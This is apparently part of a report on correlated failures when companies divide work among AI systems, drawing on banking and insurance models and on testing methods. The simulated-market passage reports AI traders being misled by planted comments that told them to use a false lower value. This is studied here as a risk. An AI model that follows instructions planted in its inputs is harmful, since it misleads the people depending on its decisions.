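Neither study weighs failures by the harm they would do. Ron and colleagues counted a program as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, although only the last is the launch decision and the other 240 are intermediate results. Nogueira and colleagues treated a solution that failed one test the same as one that failed twenty. A vote might remove many harmless errors and leave the few that cause large losses, and neither study's results would show this.

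If a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal, a bare majority is also the wrong rule. Li and Hai set the number of approvals required according to how bad each mistake is. This lowered their measure of loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50, and allowing for correlation lowered it to 50.77.

The strictest rule is to act only when every system agrees. According to Knight and Leveson, Swedish railways ran two signalling programs side by side and turned the signals red if the results differed. Correlation weakens this protection because systems that share a mistake will agree on it, but in the AI programmers' case much of the protection would have remained. If the 18 programs give the same wrong outputs, only 816 of the 17,296 groups of three, or 4.7%, would unanimously make the shared mistake, compared with 31% that would make it under majority voting. In another 72% of groups,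 the programs would disagree on those 419 inputs and the system would stop. Stopping is acceptable if a person can easily take over, as with a customer complaint, but in an anti-missile system it could be as bad as a wrong answer.

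## What happens when every organisation uses the same mix?

A company that splits its work between two AI systems does so to limit its own losses. Its competitors may choose the same two systems for the same reasons, and a fault in either system then harms all of them at once. Splitting the work can therefore make each company safer while making it more likely that many companies get into serious trouble together.

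### Two firms and two systems

Suppose two firms each have 100 units of work, and two AI systems each fail in 1% of periods, independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Both firms lose something | Total loss of 100 | Total loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses a different system | 0.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Each firm splits its work equally between the two | 1.99% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Both firms use the same single system | 1% | 0 | 1% |

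If two firms each use a different system, both lose work in the same period only when both systems fail, which happens in 0.01% of periods. If both firms instead split their work between the two systems, every failure affects both firms. Each firm then loses half its work in 1.98% of periods and all of it in another 0.01%, so shared losses are about 200 times as common. The total loss across the two firms has the same distribution either way, because each system still does 100 units of work. Someone who owned both firms could therefore ignore the difference and need only worry about the bottom row.

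For separate firms, the difference matters if losing half the work would bankrupt a firm. Firms that can absorb only 40 units go bankrupt together in 1.99% of periods if both split their work, and in 0.01% if each uses a different system. But splitting is a poor choice for each firm on its own, since it raises that firm's chance of bankruptcy from 1% to 1.99%. If the firms can absorb 60 units, splitting lowers each one's chance of bankruptcy from 1% to 0.01% and leaves the chance of a double bankruptcy at 0.01%. With two systems that either work or fail completely, the safer choice for each firm never makes a double bankruptcy more likely. This no longer holds with a third system, or with failures that vary in size.

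### Safer firms, more fragile group

Now take three firms and three independent systems, and suppose each firm can absorb a loss of 60 units but no more.

| Arrangement | A given firm goes bankrupt | At least one does | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses a different system | 1% | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Each firm gives a third of its work to each system | 0.0298% | 0.0298% | 0.0298% |
| Each firm gives half to a different main system and a quarter to each of the others | 0.0199% | 0.0298% | 0.0001% |
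| All firms use the same single system | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A firm that divides its use equally among three systems survives one failure, losing 33.3 units, but not two. Its chance of bankruptcy is about 34 times lower than with one system. But when all three firms use this mix, the same failures bankrupt them all, and they go bankrupt together about 300 times as often as they would if each used a different system.

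Whether that trade-off is bad for society depends on how much more harm three simultaneous bankruptcies do than one. If two do twice the harm of one, and each system fails in 1% of periods, using different systems is better for society only when three do more than about 100 times the harm of one. If each system failed in 10% of periods, that threshold would fall to eleven times. Shared mixes are therefore most worrying where failures are fairly frequent or where nothing could replace the whole group of organisations.

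The third arrangement avoids most of the problem. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied banks that lower their own risk by diversifying in similar ways, and suggested that regulators encourage "a more diverse diversification". In the table, a firm with its own main system goes bankrupt less often than one with equal thirds, and all three firms collapse only if every system fails. But a firm with its own main system loses more in an ordinary bad period, 50 units instead of 33.3 when that system fails.

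In Beale and colleagues' models, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk the banks carry overall and how much their holdings differ. A regulator could estimate both from the holdings of individual banks. The equivalent data for AI would be the share of each company's work done by each base model, but customers often don't know these shares.

All these figures assume that the systems fail independently. Suppose instead that a shared fault can make all three fail together, giving each pair a correlation of 0.5. If the firms switch from using a different system each to using all three in equal thirds, each firm's chance of bankruptcy still falls from 1% to 0.51%. The chance that all three firms go bankrupt rises only from 0.503% to 0.510%, because the shared fault would bankrupt them together under either arrangement.

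### What the banking models found

Wagner (2010) showed in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes a crisis that hits several banks more likely. If such a crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures, full diversification is no longer best for society, and the optimal level may be arbitrarily low.

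*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates the model with formulas. There are two banks and two assets. The assets' returns are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *s*. A bank fails if the return on its holdings is below *d*. Suppose *d* is 1% of *s*. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails 1% of the time and both fail 0.01% of the time.

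If each bank instead holds half of each asset, both fail whenever the two returns average less than *d*. This includes every case where both returns are below *d*, as well as cases where one is below *d* and the other is above it but not high enough to make up for it, such as 0.2*d* and 1.5*d*. These additional cases are exactly as likely as the cases where both are below *d*, so the chance of joint failure doubles to 0.02%.

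The banks can also exchange only a share *r* of their assets, up to half. Then

P(both fail) = (*d*/*s*)² / (1 − *r*)

and, once *r* is at least *d*/*s*,

P(a given bank fails) = (*d*/*s*)² / [2*r*(1 − *r*)]

| Share exchanged | A given bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.056% | 0.011% |
| 25% | 0.027% | 0.013% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Exchanging a tenth of the assets gives each bank nearly all the protection and adds very little to the risk of joint failure. A company might similarly give a small part of its work to a competitor's main system. The analogy works best for AI systems whose performance varies from day to day, because Wagner's assets can do slightly badly as well as disastrously.

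Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but dispute the measure. They point out that the chance of the two banks' combined return falling below 2*d* is 2*d*²/*s*² whether or not they diversify, provided both exchange the same share. Diversification therefore does no harm if a regulator looks at combined losses, just as it left the total unchanged in the example of two firms. But adding the returns together assumes that one bank's surplus covers the other's shortfall. That is true of banks that have merged, but a separate bank can fail while the other does well.

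Joint failures leave customers without a backup. A shop that takes payments through two companies can use one while the other is down, but it loses that protection if both rely on the same AI systems in the same proportions. *Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012) models this with a depositor who has money in two banks. A depositor who is indifferent to risk cares only about the sum of the two banks' chances of failure, and so wants whatever makes each bank safer. One who dislikes risk also cares how often both fail together, which the banks ignore when they choose their assets.

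In the model, the conflict arises only if there is a threshold at which a bank suddenly fails and both banks draw on the same pool of assets. If each bank could diversify across a separate set of independent assets, the conflict would disappear. With six independent AI systems, for instance, two firms could use three each and share none. But there may be far fewer independent base models than companies that need them, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

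Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, derived the exact conditions under which restricting risk-sharing among financial companies would benefit society. These conditions depend heavily on how the risks are distributed. Where restrictions help, the best outcome for society has less risk-sharing and a lower probability of massive collapses. According to Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, the key assumption is that the financial system recovers more slowly when many companies fail together. Recovery from AI failures could also be slower if a common fault disables hundreds of companies on the same day, because they would all need the same engineers and replacement systems.

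These results come from models, and each depends on an assumed cost. None of the studies measured how much worse it is for companies to fail together.

### When everyone chooses the best system

Firms may also end up sharing a single system because it is the best one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed this problem in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). According to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing one algorithm can leave society worse off even when that algorithm is better than each decision maker's alternative.

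Suppose two employers are hiring from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate, and each employer is equally likely to choose first. Each employer's staff would spot this candidate 70% of the time, independently of the other's staff. A screening algorithm would spot the candidate 85% of the time, but it would give both employers the same ranking.

| | The candidate gets one of the jobs | First employer's chance | Second employer's chance |
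|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 91% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 95.5% | 55.25% | 40.25% |
| Both use the algorithm | 85% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Each employer improves its own chance of a good hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, both are worse off than if they had relied on their own staff. Independent staff can catch a good candidate whom the other employer missed, but running the same algorithm again can't. Sharing the algorithm therefore lowers the average result as well as making errors coincide. The average can't fall in this way when firms merely divide work among equally reliable systems.

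Ross and colleagues cite Bommasani and colleagues (2022) and Toups and colleagues (2023) as showing that shared families of models produce similar outcomes across many deployments. As a result, every organisation can turn down the same person. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. All ten would refuse about one good applicant in 10 trillion if their errors were independent, but one in 20 if their errors were identical. The agreement that Kim and colleagues found when models rated CVs lies between those extremes.

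### AI traders in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues argue that such tests leave out the effect of one decision on others. In a market, every trade moves the price that the next trader sees. Unlike the two firms' total losses, a market's are not fixed, because one trader's mistake can make everyone else's worse.

The researchers tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five responses to each scenario and removed the part of its trades that the price gap explained. They then measured how closely the remainders matched across the 21 pairs of models. A remainder can be a mistake or a sensible response to other information, such as a trend.

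The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more alike their remainders were. This held whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by exam questions or by people's votes on chatbots' answers. Capability and whether the models shared a provider together explained 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs using the exam measure, and 47% using the votes. Sharing a provider had no statistically significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

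That is too strong a conclusion from so few models. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider. A test with three such pairs could easily miss a substantial effect. The 21 pairs are also not independent observations, since every model appears in six of them. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if they leaned towards the same mistakes.

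In the experiment, one model's remainder had an average variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models could not reduce this below 0.010, however many were combined. By the formula for the variance floor, this implies a correlation of about 0.48, so combining any number of these models reduces variance no more than combining about two independent ones would.

The floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance, so a higher correlation among strong models does not by itself mean a higher floor. If the correlation doubles while the variance halves, the floor stays the same. Ross and colleagues make this point but report only one floor, for the whole panel. Their data therefore show that stronger models behave more alike, but not whether a group of strong models is riskier than a group of weak ones.

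They then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value began at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after another third. Some traders were AI agents and the rest bought and sold at random. As the share of AI agents grew, the price stayed closer to the true value. In markets with only AI traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable but traded least aggressively, so its pricing errors took longer to disappear. Similar behaviour helped here because the traders shared good information and pushed the price the same way.

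In another experiment, each AI trader received eight comments every round claiming that the displayed value of the asset was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, a trader who believed the comments would put the value below 100 and sell. With only AI traders, the average error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's. When the comments were neutral, all of the three models' orders did.

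These numbers measure what happens when everyone receives the same convincing falsehood. The comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so following instructions caused much of the error. Sharing a corrupted record did much less damage in Zinner's experiment. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the damage depends heavily on how persuasive and uniform the bad information is.

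Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so the simulations can't show whether a mixture would have done better. They also used few repetitions, five for each condition in the first experiment and three in the second. Ross and colleagues do offer a theoretical answer. They divide the variance of the remainder into a part shared within a model family, a part shared by all traders because of their common circumstances, and a part unique to each trader. In a large market divided equally among *K* families, the floor is then

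shared by all traders + (shared within a family) / *K*

Adding families shrinks only the second term. False news that reaches every trader belongs to the first, and mixing models leaves it untouched.

Incentives are also a problem, much as they were for the two employers. Ross and colleagues note that each organisation has reason to pick the most capable model, even if everyone would be better off with more variety. A company that chose a weaker model to add variety would bear the full loss in performance and get little of the benefit.

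### Many claims at once

Insurers depend on their customers having losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing all its work in a given period. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims per period, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. If half the firms rely on one AI system and half on another, the chance of 500 claims in a period is 1.98%.

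It might then urge every customer to split its work between the two systems. That alone wouldn't lower the total loss. When one system fails, the insurer faces 1,000 claims of 50 units instead of 500 claims of 100. What it pays depends on the terms of the policies:

| When one of the two systems fails, the insurer pays | Each firm uses one system | Each firm splits its work |
|---|---|---|
| The full loss | 50,000 | 50,000 |
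| Each firm's loss above a deductible of 20 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Each firm's loss up to a limit of 40 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

A deductible makes the split cheaper for the insurer because it applies to twice as many claims. A limit has the opposite effect because it reduces payouts on large claims but not small ones. So an insurer that lowers its limits to protect itself becomes more exposed to customers who all use the same mix.

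In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a report on this kind of risk. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report distinguishes concentration, where many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail alike without a common outage. When failures are correlated, an insurer may find the connection only when similar claims, complaints or lawsuits arrive from unrelated companies. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that such failures could spread across entire industries.

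The report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread:

- limited losses that people understand, which existing insurance can in principle cover
- losses with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable
- systemic risks whose causes and scale nobody can determine in advance

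The failure of one of two known systems belongs in the second zone, and an insurer could at least add up its exposure to each. A weakness that several providers unknowingly share is closer to the fourth zone. Cueto reports that the authors think especially large systemic losses may need schemes that combine public and private money, like those for natural catastrophes and terrorism.

The evidence here is expert judgement. The St. Gallen researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026, including 36 Zurich executives. Their main example of a shared dependency was a faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, which did not involve AI. The interviews are good evidence of what worries a large insurer, but they don't measure the correlation between failures that it would need to price the risk. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) reports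 that pricing these risks is becoming harder.

The researchers list rising premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible signs that AI risks are becoming uninsurable. The market had not clearly reached that point by the summer. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, rather than adding exclusions.

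### What regulators could do

The European Systemic Risk Board watches for threats to the European Union's financial system as a whole. In December 2025 its Advisory Scientific Committee published *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a report that does not bind banks. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that institutions adopting similar models may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable outputs.

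A supervisor who checks banks one at a time could make the problem worse. If each bank must have a second AI provider, all of them may pick the same leading pair, and every bank would still pass. Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi argue that effective regulation may need to account for how banks' choices make their risks more alike. For AI, Ross and colleagues propose audits of how similarly whole populations of models behave, alongside tests of individual models. They also raise the possibility of requiring companies to disclose where their models come from.

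Even with that information, a regulator would have to decide whether to reward or penalise a bank for diversifying. Banks must hold capital, a reserve of their owners' money, against losses. Cadenas and colleagues explain that Wagner's argument would mean requiring more capital from diversified banks, while their own, based on value-at-risk, would mean requiring less. For banks that divide work among AI systems, Wagner's approach makes more sense when joint failures do much more harm than separate ones. It would still be a mistake to require more capital from every bank that uses several systems, since a bank whose mix differs from its competitors' can be safer without making a general collapse more likely.

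## How could one test whether a particular mix is safer?

To compare mixes, a company can run every candidate system on the same cases and work out what each mix would have lost. The systems' separate test scores aren't enough, because they don't show which failures coincide. Correlations between pairs of systems aren't enough either when a mix has three or more, because they don't determine the chance that all of them fail together.

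### A procedure

1. Collect test cases in batches that resemble real days of work, including days when similar cases arrive together, such as a product recall.
2. Give every batch to every candidate system, set up exactly as it would be in use.
3. Score the harm from each failure on a scale fixed in advance, such as the cost of putting it right.
4. For each batch, calculate what each mix would have lost.
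5. Compare the mixes' expected shortfall at every level, from the single worst batch to the average of all of them.

The fourth step preserves the dependence between systems, because a batch that defeats two systems counts against both halves of the work at once. The company can use the same records to evaluate any other split, such as 80/20 instead of 50/50, without rerunning the tests. The mix's loss is the weighted average of the systems' losses if each system's harm is proportional to its share, but it is the largest of those losses if every system holds the same secret.

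The company should manually check any batch that every system fails, because faulty grading can look like joint failure, as it did with Chen's mathematics questions.

Suppose a company tests three systems, A, B and C, on ten days' work. The first three columns of figures each show the loss if that system did all 100 units, and the rest show the loss if the units were split equally between systems.

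| Test day | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 to 10, each | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Averaging each column's worst days gives its expected shortfall:

| Days included | A alone | A and B | A and C | B and C |
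|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Worst 2 | 50 | 45 | 35 | 40 |
| Worst 3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Worst 5 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Worst 7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15 |
| All 10 | 10 | 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The mix of A and C dominates the mix of B and C, because its expected shortfall is never higher, including at the levels left out of the table. A and B look identical when tested separately, since each loses 80 on one day and 20 on another, but only B loses its 20 on C's worst day.

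The mix of A and C can't be ranked against the mix of A and B. It halves the loss on the worst day, but its average loss is higher because C makes small mistakes on most days. A company that can absorb 3 units a day without harm should prefer A and C, while one that cares only about the average should prefer A and B. The mix of A and B dominates A alone, as the theorem implies, but it still loses 80 on day 1.

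These rankings treat all ten days as equally common. If days like day 2 were more common in practice than days like day 3, the mix of A and C would have a higher average loss than the mix of B and C, and would no longer dominate it. The company therefore needs to weight each kind of day by its expected frequency.

### Tests that cover every possible split

Three systems can share work in infinitely many ways, so a company can't compare all the mixes one by one. *Testing for Stochastic Dominance with Diversification Possibilities* (Post, 2001) solved this problem for investments by starting from people's preferences. To show that no other mix can be better for everyone, it is enough to find one risk-averse person who would choose the given mix over every other.

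Applied to losses, the method gives each test day a weight for how much one more unit of loss would hurt that day. The weights can't be lower on days when the mix loses more, because the person dislikes risk. The mix passes if some set of weights makes its weighted total loss no higher than that of any single system. It then also does at least as well as every other mix, because a mix's weighted total is an average of its members' totals. A computer can search for the weights using linear programming.

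In the example, the mix of A and B passes with equal weights because no option has an average loss below 10. System C alone fails because A loses nothing on C's worst day, and the mix of A and C dominates C.

Post applied the test to the S&P 500 share index and 25 other portfolios, using 894 months of returns. None of the 25 dominated the index by itself. But when Post allowed mixes of them, the index failed the test, and it passed in only 3 of 1,000 resampled versions of the data. A company that compares its current system only with other single systems could miss a better mix in the same way. However, a failed test doesn't identify the better mix. The mix that Post's calculation produced lost more than the index in the October 1987 crash, so it did not dominate the index.

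Kuosmanen's *Efficient Diversification According to Stochastic Dominance Criteria* (2004) uses the same kind of record as the table of test days. It lists each investment's return in each state of the world, so the returns of any mix reflect which investments did badly together. According to Post, an earlier version of Kuosmanen's test required far more computation because the number of variables grew with the square of the number of observations.

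Both methods describe the sample, which may not match the true distribution. Post reports that when two alternatives have the same true distribution, one can appear to rank above the other up to 50% of the time in samples of 1,000 observations. In Post's own simulations, the test needed at least 1,500 to 2,000 observations to detect an inefficient portfolio reasonably reliably.

A company can check how fragile its ranking is by bootstrapping. It draws days at random from its record, allowing repeats, to build a new record of the same length, then compares the mixes again. It does this many times. Each draw must keep every system's loss from that day together, because drawing the losses separately would destroy the dependence between them. In the ten-day example, the mix of A and C stops dominating the mix of B and C whenever day 2 is drawn more often than day 3, which happens in about 35%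 of the new records. Ten days are far too few to justify choosing between the two mixes.

### "Almost" dominance

Dominance can fail because of preferences that hardly anyone has. In *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, Leshno and Levy (2002) compare one dollar for certain with a 99% chance of a million dollars and a 1% chance of nothing. Neither dominates, because someone who gets no benefit from money beyond the first dollar would take the certain dollar.

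Leshno and Levy's solution, almost stochastic dominance, allows small violations. A ranking holds if the part of the area between the two curves that contradicts it is no more than a chosen share of the total. They acknowledge that the choice of share is subjective and suggest experiments to find out what share most people would accept.

Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, found an error in the version of almost stochastic dominance for people who dislike risk. In their counterexample, one prospect pays 2 with probability 75% and 5 otherwise, and the other pays 3 with probability 75% and 1 otherwise. The original rule puts the violation at 20% and implies that everyone with suitably moderate preferences will choose the first prospect, but they constructed an example of someone with such preferences who chooses the second. Their corrected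 rule measures the violation using the curves that define second-order dominance (for losses, the curves of expected excess) and puts it at 37.5%.

The corrected rule still requires that a mix have an average loss no higher than the other's to almost dominate it. The mix of A and C doesn't meet this requirement, because its average loss is 11.5, compared with 10 for the mix of A and B. This rules it out even though it has the smaller expected excess over more than 99% of the area between the two mixes' curves.

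Almost dominance is a risky tool for judging tail risk. Suppose one mix loses 10 units every day, while another loses nothing except on one day in 2,000, when it loses all 100. The violation is only about 4% of the area, so with a limit of 5% the second mix almost dominates the first. A company that would go bankrupt after losing 50 units might still prefer the first mix. The rule excludes such companies because it covers only people whose cost curves bend at most 19 times as sharply at one loss as at another. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes a variant that deliberately excludes extremely risk-averse preferences. That may suit ordinary investors, but a company worried about catastrophic failure needs to know at which losses the violation occurs, however small its area.

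### Dominance tests for single language models

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) used second-order dominance to compare 12 language models on 5,000 instructions. It combined eight automatic scores into one number for each answer, then compared the average score of each model's worst answers, at every cutoff from the very worst to all of them. The paper's "portfolio" is a combination of scores for one model, not a mix of models.

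Their results show why the tail needs its own test. Flan-T5 had the worst tail of the 12 models but ranked sixth by win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses.

To rank all 12 models, Nitsure and colleagues averaged each model's violations against the others and put the model with the smallest average first. This method ranks every pair, including those that dominance leaves unranked. In the ten-day example, it would put the mix of A and C above the mix of A and B, although a risk-neutral company would choose the opposite. The theory behind their significance tests also assumes that scores vary smoothly, whereas losses from rare failures are zero on most days.

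Some of the same researchers extended the approach. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) tests several scores together, accounting for how one model's scores depend on one another. This differs from how two models' failures depend on each other. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to search for options that no alternative dominates, with investment portfolios among its applications. A company could in principle use this method to set each AI system's share of a mix.

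A full ranking can also suggest more certainty than the data support. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) found that many language models that appeared to differ in rank were not statistically distinguishable. Their method leaves such models unranked.

None of these papers tests a mix of models. A company could test one by calculating the mix's loss on each case and treating the mix as one more model.

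### How many trials rule out a rare joint failure?

If two systems fail together with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no joint failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications. After *n* operations without a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

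To rule out a joint failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. If each trial is one day of work, that requires 82 years of records. A single joint failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

Weaker conclusions need much less testing. For two systems that each fail on 1% of trials, the requirements are:

| To rule out a correlation above | Joint failure rate | Trials without a joint failure |
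|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 590 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 2,750 |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 15,100 |
| 0 | 0.010% | 30,000 |

A company can therefore find out with fairly little testing that its two systems are not close copies, but showing that they are nearly independent is far harder. Even two independent systems would have only a 22% chance of getting through 15,100 trials without both failing on the same one.

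The trials must also differ enough to count separately. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Thousands of answers to one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from another.

Testing one answer per request isn't enough either. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took one answer per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they took 10,000. Which of two models ranked as safer also changed as the number of answers grew.

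Better statistical methods can reduce the amount of testing needed. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the requests most likely to produce bad behaviour in a small test to forecast what would happen with up to a thousand times as many requests. Both papers study one model at a time, but a company with such estimates for two systems on the same requests could multiply the two probabilities for each request and average the results, as in Littlewood and Miller's formula. This would estimate how often the models fail together without waiting to observe it, though it would miss outages and other causes outside the models.

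For the most dangerous uses, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concludes that standard methods would need impractical amounts of testing. Their related paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, adds that at very low failure rates, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise describes the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest".

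A larger sample also can't reveal a cause of failure that hasn't yet occurred. Before November 2025, a company could have collected years of records from ChatGPT and Claude without learning that one oversized file at Cloudflare could cut off access to both.

### Deliberate stress

The company can test for shared failures by giving every system the same corrupted customer record, contradictory instructions or attacker-written message, and counting how many fail. It can also disconnect a login service or network in a test environment to see which systems stop working.

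The company should also give each system a different bad input, as in Zinner's experiment, to separate the effect of sharing a bad input from the general difficulty of handling corrupted records.

Stress tests measure what happens once the cause is present, but not how often it arises. Suppose two systems both fail on 60% of the days when a certain corruption arrives, and never fail together otherwise. If the corruption arrives on one day in 1,000, their joint failure rate is 0.06%. If it arrives on one day in 100, the rate is 0.6%. The company may not know the true frequency, but it can calculate how high the frequency would have to be for a different mix to be better. It should then judge whether that frequency is plausible.

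Stress days need their own weights in the loss table. If a company adds 50 of them to 100 ordinary days and weights every day equally, it will calculate expected shortfall as if one day in three were a stress day.

### Testing again after an update

Test results apply to a particular version of a model with particular instructions, tools and settings. An update to one system may correct a fault or introduce one that the other system already has. Thirty thousand clean trials with the old version are therefore much weaker evidence about the new one, and nobody can run 30,000 more after every small change.

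A company can compare versions on a fixed set of cases and add new ones each time, since developers may have trained the new version on the old cases. The set should include the stress tests, where a few dozen runs may reveal a large change. Where providers let customers choose when to switch versions, the company can also update one system at a time, so that part of the work stays with a version with a track record.

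### Choosing dissimilar systems from their answers

Full tests are expensive, so a company may want a cheaper way to decide which systems to test together. Tieman and Markou's compression measure needs only samples of the systems' writing, not an answer key. Compression shortens text by using its patterns, including any that two answers share.

Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers to each open-ended request from each of their 38 models. For two answers *x* and *y*, let *C* be the compressed length, and let *xy* be one answer followed by the other. The distance between them is

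[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Suppose the answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they take 900 bytes together, they share nothing the compressor can use, and the distance is (900 − 400)/500 = 1. If they take 600, the distance is 0.4.

To remove the effect of the answers' length and characters, they shuffled the bytes of each answer 20 times, which changes only their order, and measured the distances again. For each request, they used the shuffled distances to predict the real ones across all 703 pairs of models. A pair's score is the real distance minus the predicted one, averaged over the 100 requests. A higher score means the two models are less similar.

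The adjustment can distinguish pairs with nearly the same raw distance. Granite and Hermes had a raw distance of 0.675, and GPT-5.6 and Grok had 0.678. After the adjustment, Granite and Hermes scored −0.047, meaning they were closer than their length and characters would suggest, while GPT-5.6 and Grok scored +0.013, meaning they were farther apart than expected.

The average partial correlation between these scores and shared wrong answers was −0.216, which explains only about 5% of the variation in rank left after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The uncertainty range excluded zero on four of the ten individual benchmarks. The average weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers used better software to measure meaning, though versions of the score that removed each model's general tendencies held up better. Results were also weaker with the common compression programs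 gzip and bzip2.

Higher-scoring pairs also failed together less often, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer, which is the most useful finding for a company that divides its work. The clearest practical gain was in voting. Tieman and Markou used their measure to pick the 200 most diverse of all 501,942 possible groups of five models, then compared them with equally accurate groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, a drop of about a tenth, and 72.4 correct answers instead of 71.6. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups mostly left more questions unanswered.

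The study leaves open whether the measure predicts rare and very harmful failures, or failures among agents. Tieman and Markou think agents' shared habits could compound as they pass messages to one another. Two systems can also write very differently while depending on the same network or customer database, and comparing their answers would not detect this.
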